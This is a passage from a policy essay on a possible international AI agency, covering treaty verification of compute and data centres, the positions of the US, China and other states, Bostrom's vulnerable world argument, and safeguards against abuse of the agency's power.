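| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

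The "yes" for data centres is encouraging because Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. But the five years start only when somebody begins the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranked 20 hardware-based methods. Those most needed to verify a treaty, such as counting operations on the chip and proving how a model was trained, were still in research and development. In 2026 IFP, a US think tank, was still recommending that the US and China jointly prepare verification measures and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity. Governments have therefore probably done little of the work that the estimate assumes.

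Researchers differ on how soon the equipment could be ready. Harack and colleagues thought that separate monitoring devices, placed outside the AI chips, might take as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around both these devices and the chips' own security features until research had progressed substantially. Replacing insecure chips would be slow, and replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

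At the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) was more sceptical. He argued that the difficulty of verification makes AI fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, although he considered national rules on how people apply AI broadly feasible. Martin and Kelly are right about reporting and auditing, which need mainly access and cooperation. But the evidence doesn't yet support the same confidence about verifying compliance by a government determined to cheat.

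### What could make checking harder

MIRI used an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. If that continues, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, far fewer than satellites can reliably detect. Because the largest data centres keep growing, inspectors might still be able to monitor the newest models but lose track of models with abilities that were new a few years earlier.

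Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that finding hidden sites will become unworkable first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known sites will stay workable for longer. Baker and colleagues accepted that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely, but thought verification could give governments time to understand each new ability and prepare defences before it spread.

States could try to gain more time by restricting research into more efficient methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a rule, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and Scher acknowledged that others might prove undesirable. Inspectors would have to police scientific ideas, which a few people can develop and share without a large data centre.

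Open-weight models also spread abilities, because anyone can download their weights and then run or change them. In late 2026 the best ones were only some months behind the best closed models, so inspections that covered only closed models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long. Inspectors can easily see that a company has published a model, but they can't visit everyone who has downloaded it. Most of the methods that Baker and colleagues examined apply only to jobs that use thousands of chips for months, so they would miss a person running a downloaded model on a few chips. States would have to test open models before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

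Whether a treaty should cover military work is a harder choice, because the same chips and general-purpose models can serve both civilian and military uses. If the treaty exempts military work, a government can call a forbidden training run military. If it doesn't, foreign inspectors need access to some of the most secret computers in the country. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspections would reveal less. This wouldn't help with AI inside drones and other weapons, because they move around and an army could change their software after the inspectors had left.

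Commercial secrets may be easier to protect. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. A company would send in its encrypted model and records, inspectors would send in their tests, and only the results would leave. Both sides would first have to examine the machines for hidden functions. Researchers still have to work out how to build such a centre and secure it against the world's best hackers.

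### Which rules states could check

States could already check compliance with rules about things that are public or too large to hide. They can see whether a company has published a model's weights or its safety policy, and whether a country has built a data centre of hundreds of megawatts. With the chipmakers' records, they could also check where most new chips go. A joint laboratory's compliance would be fairly easy to check, because its members would have their own staff inside.

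Inspectors would need several more years of research and equipment development before they could catch a government that lies about complying with limits on the compute used in a training run or on what a large data centre may do. Where companies and governments cooperate, auditors could check much of this sooner from records and interviews. They could also check in this way whether companies meet a duty to test models before wide release, although it would be easier to confirm that a company had run the tests than that the tests were good enough.

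Inspectors may never be able to check compliance with a limit so low that a few hundred chips could exceed it, how people use downloaded models, or the detailed behaviour of AI in weapons. They also cannot verify a promise that a model is safe in every situation. In these cases, states would have to depend more on secure software, protected laboratories and other defences that work even if no one finds the culprit.

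## Whether states would agree, and who would control the body

Better inspection methods would achieve little if the United States and China refused to admit inspectors. Step 5 of the escalation argument, that a body with enforcement powers would reduce the risk with acceptable downsides, therefore depends on the countries with frontier developers consenting to the body and on everyone else having reason to trust whoever controls it. Meeting both conditions is hard because the concessions most likely to win over powerful states, such as a veto, are the ones that weaker states most resent.

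### The American refusal

The US government has repeatedly rejected a global body. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, ruled out centralised control and "global governance of AI" at the Security Council in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In another statement to the UN that year, US officials called attempts to control AI through global bodies counterproductive. They argued that AI governance must respect national sovereignty and that unnecessary restrictions could hold back progress.

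The administration had other motives too. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", so he doubted the danger that would justify an agency. He also wanted American AI to become the world's benchmark, and the government was promoting American standards alongside it. A global body that wrote its own standards would compete with that plan.

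Kratsios repeated this position in New Delhi, according to Common Dreams, and the incidents of 2026 did not change it. On 22 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real systems that summer, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

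Washington did become more willing to deal with Beijing directly. Besides the incident channel, the two governments scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). By 17 November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

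The companies an agency would inspect are less hostile to the idea than the White House is. On 12 September, Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down and for independent evaluators to have complete access to frontier labs. Altman and Musk supported him, while Huang of Nvidia thought the fears were overblown. Trump called the existential threat a "hoax". Roytburg (2026) describes this dispute in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* and notes that Altman and Amodei were due to brief the Security Council the day after Trump's speech. At the briefing, they asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, but not for an international inspectorate.

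A later president could take a different view. The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before, under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the START treaties. But a new treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

### China's organisation

China says it wants a global AI body and has founded one. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brazil and Ethiopia also joined, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which describes the organisation as outside the UN system.

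The agreement commits the organisation to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi presented it as a response to the global South's call. He also promised 5,000 training places over five years. None of these reports mentions a power to inspect a developer or penalise a member. On that evidence, China has created another forum for talks and assistance and has not offered to open its own laboratories to inspection.

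Some lawyers hope the organisation will become more than that. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes giving it binding safety standards and the authority to monitor compliance. States would add duties through protocols as they reached agreement. Each member would have an equal vote in the plenary, so that developing countries could not be ignored. This is one scholar's proposal, and even it leaves out military AI. The United States is also unlikely to accept inspectors from a body that its main rival founded and hosts.

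### Governments that want more

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland launched the closest thing to an official request for a stronger body. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text. The first signatories, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

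This is nearly the escalation argument in a single sentence, but its final step is weaker. If a threshold were crossed, governments would meet, but nothing in the text would oblige them to do anything at the meeting. Agreeing to "explore" the institution also commits nobody to creating it. According to Roytburg, neither the United States nor China supported the call. Kazakhstan both signed it and helped found China's organisation, so countries need not choose between the two.

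Other leaders spoke about control of AI in the same week but did not agree on who should have it. President Lula of Brazil wanted regulation of AI and large technology companies. Macron said that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model, according to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), a report on a South Korean news site. The project would make France and its partners less dependent on American and Chinese companies, but it would also add a frontier developer, and inspectors could not control the model once people had downloaded it.

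The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wanted countries to act without waiting for a global body. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), its president urged every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar unsafe companies from its own market.

Britain has chosen a milder approach. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

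- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third aim could lead to real inspections, but Burnham has not proposed an agency or penalties, and Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish standards only for discussion. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 is a sensible place to seek it, since both are members. But the G20 works by consensus, so the compact can go only as far as the more reluctant of the two allows.

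### A sceptic at the nuclear agency

Even Grossi, who runs the IAEA, told a Russian state news agency in July 2026 that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. According to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he thought algorithms were too complex for anyone to lump together everything happening in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to govern it. He preferred some common criteria and minimum guarantees from the leading companies, and compared this to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

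Grossi knows better than almost anyone how inspection fails, but complexity is mainly an objection to an agency for all of AI. The IAEA counts certain materials at certain sites; it does not govern all of nuclear physics. An AI body that checked only the largest training runs would also avoid much of the complexity. Someone would still have to check whether the companies were keeping their guarantees. Grossi may also have been cautious for diplomatic reasons. Argentina had nominated him to succeed Guterres, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate.

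### Why governments hold back

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was the principal researcher for the UN advisory body. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he observes that most governments outside the European Union have been wary even of national AI laws, because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad. An international agency would calm that fear if it bound every competitor equally. But a government that doubts it would be bound equally with its competitors will see the agency as a further risk to its competitiveness.

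Governments have also lost power to companies. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Chesterman writes that when governments have tried to use existing laws against technology companies, the companies' lawyers have hopelessly outmatched theirs. A government in that position may be unable to keep its treaty promises, even if it wants to.

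Many developing countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its misuse, and few have had any part in writing the rules. The advisory body found that the seven wealthy G7 countries had joined all of the prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred states had joined none.

Chesterman calls this a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest", because those who could restrain AI have little reason to, while those who most want it restrained lack the power. The Netherlands is a partial exception. It signed the Nordic call and is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The Dutch government could in principle allow exports of those machines only to buyers that accept inspections, but this would mean confronting the United States, its most important ally, and the machines already installed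 would keep working.

### Weapons without a substitute

Even a government that took the danger seriously might refuse, for military reasons, to limit AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear historical case of a great power holding back from developing a powerful weapon unless it had a substitute.

The pattern fits the treaties that worked. The superpowers gave up chemical and biological weapons while they still had nuclear ones. The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences may be an exception, but both doubted that such defences would work, and the United States left the treaty in 2002 when it wanted to build some. No other technology offers what advanced AI might offer an army, from planning operations to finding weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

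The need for secrecy makes the problem worse. A cyber weapon loses most of its value once the other side knows about it and can repair the weakness it exploits, whereas artillery shells still work after inspectors have counted them. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the great powers have never submitted to monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's inspections of smaller countries.

Past cases cannot settle whether states would agree, because there are few of them and none involved a technology that could plan and act by itself. If generals came to believe that an advanced model was as likely to harm their own side as the enemy, they would give up less by restricting it. So far, neither the US nor the Chinese government acts as though it believes this.

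Emery-Xu and colleagues think only four arrangements could govern states' military use of AI:

1. Only a few countries have advanced AI, as in the "NPT+". This is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent.
2. States or an international body monitor AI development everywhere and enforce limits on it.
3. One international organisation controls the most advanced AI.
4. One country or company pulls so far ahead that it dominates the rest.

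The fourth needs nobody's agreement, and they call it "perhaps not unlikely". States that reject an agency because it would concentrate power should therefore compare it with a world in which one government or company has that power anyway. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave the Security Council a similar warning, urging governments not to cede national sovereignty to companies or their models, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

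### An international monopoly

Under the third arrangement, an international monopoly, a single organisation would develop the most advanced AI for its members, and nobody else could build anything comparable. Many thinkers in the early nuclear age preferred this solution for nuclear technology, and the Baruch Plan was a version of it.

This would require less invasive monitoring than limits on national programmes would, probably because any large training run outside the organisation would be a breach, whatever its purpose.

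A monopoly might also avoid the historical pattern by offering the missing substitute. The United States and China would stop building the most advanced models alone, but each would have a share in the joint one. They would accept this only if they were sure of keeping that share. In a crisis, the American government could seize computers located in California, and China could seize those in Shanghai. American planners in 1946 proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries so that no government could gain much by seizing those on its own soil. That works less well for AI, because anyone who copies a model at one site has all of it.

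The organisation could require several governments to approve any use of the model, for instance by splitting the password among seven governments so that any five could unlock it. This would stop one government from using the model secretly, but a coalition of five could still use it against the other two. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a monopoly could erode national sovereignty, and they think it is too soon to tell which international option is most feasible.

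### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most far-reaching case for global enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to undo an invention. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck.

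Real atomic bombs need rare materials and large factories. His main example is an imaginary version of nuclear physics in which anyone could set one off by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to do this, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and cities could not survive for long.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. The default condition has three features:

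- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- the world has no reliable way to solve serious coordination problems between states;
- people have such varied motives that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

If individuals could destroy cities, governments would need to police everyone closely enough to stop attacks before they happened. If an arms race gave each state a reason to strike first, the world would need a global authority that could restrain states. Bostrom thought that general protection against black balls would take both this level of policing and a global authority.

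He claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also said there was one strong reason for his remedies, which other reasons might outweigh. His argument therefore supports an AI agency less strongly than it may seem to, because it shows what states would need if AI turned out to be a black ball but does not show that AI is one.

Bostrom acknowledged that his remedies are dangerous. Constant surveillance could help despots suppress revolts, and an intolerant majority could use it to control how everyone lives. A global authority would be further from ordinary people than any national government, and more exposed to capture. It would also be a single point of failure. When one country adopts a terrible system, people can see better ones elsewhere, but under a bad world government they might never be able to make that comparison. He added that building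 a surveillance system is risky even if it is left switched off, because somebody may later activate it. The same objection applies to a treaty that creates dormant powers to be activated by a later trigger.

For AI, the two remedies would lead to different agencies. As long as dangerous models need tens of thousands of chips, inspectors can visit data centres and leave everyone else alone. If a few chips were enough, no agency could prevent misuse without watching what millions of people did on their computers. The advisory body's condition that risks be "more concentrated" therefore matters for liberty as well as practicality. An agency that would be acceptable when the danger comes from ten companies could become intolerable if the danger spread and the agency kept pursuing it.

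### Keeping the agency's power in check

Most people worry less about an AI agency becoming a world tyranny than that its staff might abuse their access, or that a powerful government or company might capture it. Companies are better placed to do so because they employ most of the experts. According to Chesterman, about 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI now go into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago. An agency would have to recruit many of its inspectors from the companies they would inspect, and those inspectors might hope to return.

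Waiting periods between jobs and inspection teams of mixed nationality would reduce that problem, though the agency would lose some expertise. States could also limit the agency's mandate, for instance to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A narrow mandate is probably the best single protection, since an agency with no right to see personal data or regulate speech would be much less able to become oppressive. But keeping the mandate narrow is difficult. If the compute needed for a given ability continued to fall by two-thirds a year, the limit would have to drop to about 10²⁴ within four years to cover equally capable models. The agency would then oversee many more companies and universities, even though its purpose had not changed. Requiring a new vote of the members for each reduction would at least make them decide openly how far to lower the limit as dangerous models come to need less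 compute.

Courts offer another check. In 2001 the UN Security Council froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on suspicion of financing terrorism. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the European measure that applied the freeze to him, because he had not had a fair chance to defend himself. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and in 2012 it removed him from its sanctions list. Courts can therefore restrain even a very powerful international body, but Kadi's case took more than a decade. Suspending an AI company's model for that long would ruin the company. A special court with short deadlines would be better, as long as states kept it running. The World Trade Organization's appeals court stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

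An expiry date would let states end an agency that had gone wrong without having to agree on what was wrong with it. If the treaty lasted ten years and needed a two-thirds vote to continue, the agency would have to keep its members' support. But a country whose participation was essential could demand concessions for its vote, and companies might prepare banned projects as the date approached. States can also remove the expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

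### Two classes of states

That extension shows the risk of building inequality into a treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons had accepted inferior status in return for a promise of disarmament talks, and by agreeing to the extension in 1995 they gave up their best opportunity to insist that the promise be kept. India never joined because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it now has nuclear weapons. An NPT+ for AI would create the same division between countries, over a technology that could affect every part of an economy.

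States could reduce the division by letting any country develop advanced AI once it met published safety standards. That would be fairer in principle, but few countries could afford the data centres, the countries already developing it would write the standards, and inspectors would have more to monitor with each new developer.

Sharing the benefits is a more realistic reply. Bengio told the Security Council that benefits such as medical advances should be shared globally, and the Völkerrechtsblog post suggests a technology fund and a jointly run pool of computing power. An agency could share medicines, scientific results and supervised access to models without giving anyone the models themselves. Such promises are credible mainly when the money comes first, as it did when the ozone treaty's fund paid developing countries to replace banned chemicals. Even then, sharing benefits addresses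 poverty better than it addresses unequal power, because the countries that receive the benefits depend on those who provide them.

### Vetoes and voting rules

If the strongest states can veto findings against themselves, the rules apply only to everyone else. But without any protection, those states will probably stay out, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Voting rules can give them partial protection. Suppose six of a council's 30 members have frontier developers or make essential equipment, and inspectors accuse one of those six, Country A, of a breach.

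| Rule for confirming the breach | What Country A needs to block it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six has a veto | Its own vote | The strongest are exempt |
| Simple majority of 16 | 14 allies | The six may refuse to join |
| Two-thirds of all members and a majority of the six | 2 allies among the six | Blocs can protect their members |
| The finding stands unless three-quarters reject it | 22 allies | Inspectors have great power |

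The third rule, which resembles the one the ozone treaty uses to speed up its cuts, looks like a reasonable compromise if there are several strong states. No country could block its own punishment alone, and the 24 weaker members could not punish a strong one unless most of the strong states agreed. But if only the United States and China had frontier developers, a majority of the strong states would require both, so each would have a veto. Excluding the accused from the vote would leave its rival to decide, which neither would accept. So the more the risk is concentrated in a few states, the harder it is to find a voting rule that would restrain them without deterring them from joining.

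The fourth rule avoids this difficulty by giving the decision to technical staff. It would probably suit findings of fact, such as whether a company exceeded a limit, especially if a court could review them. Governments are less likely to let technical staff decide penalties.

### The cost of delay

An agency could also do harm by being slow. Suppose its reviews delayed an AI system that would lead to a medicine saving 200,000 lives a year. A three-month delay would lead to 50,000 deaths that the medicine could have prevented. If the disaster that the agency exists to prevent would kill 100 million people, the reviews would have to reduce its probability by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, to save as many lives on average. How easily someone believes the reviews would achieve this will depend on how seriously they take the danger.

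States could reduce the burden of review by exempting specialised scientific tools and setting a deadline for each review, after which a company could go ahead. Exemptions would help less than they once would have, because general-purpose models now do much of the scientific work and are also the models that most need review. Deadlines are more promising, provided the agency has enough staff to meet them. Otherwise a company could submit its most dangerous model when the agency is busiest and go ahead once the deadline passes.
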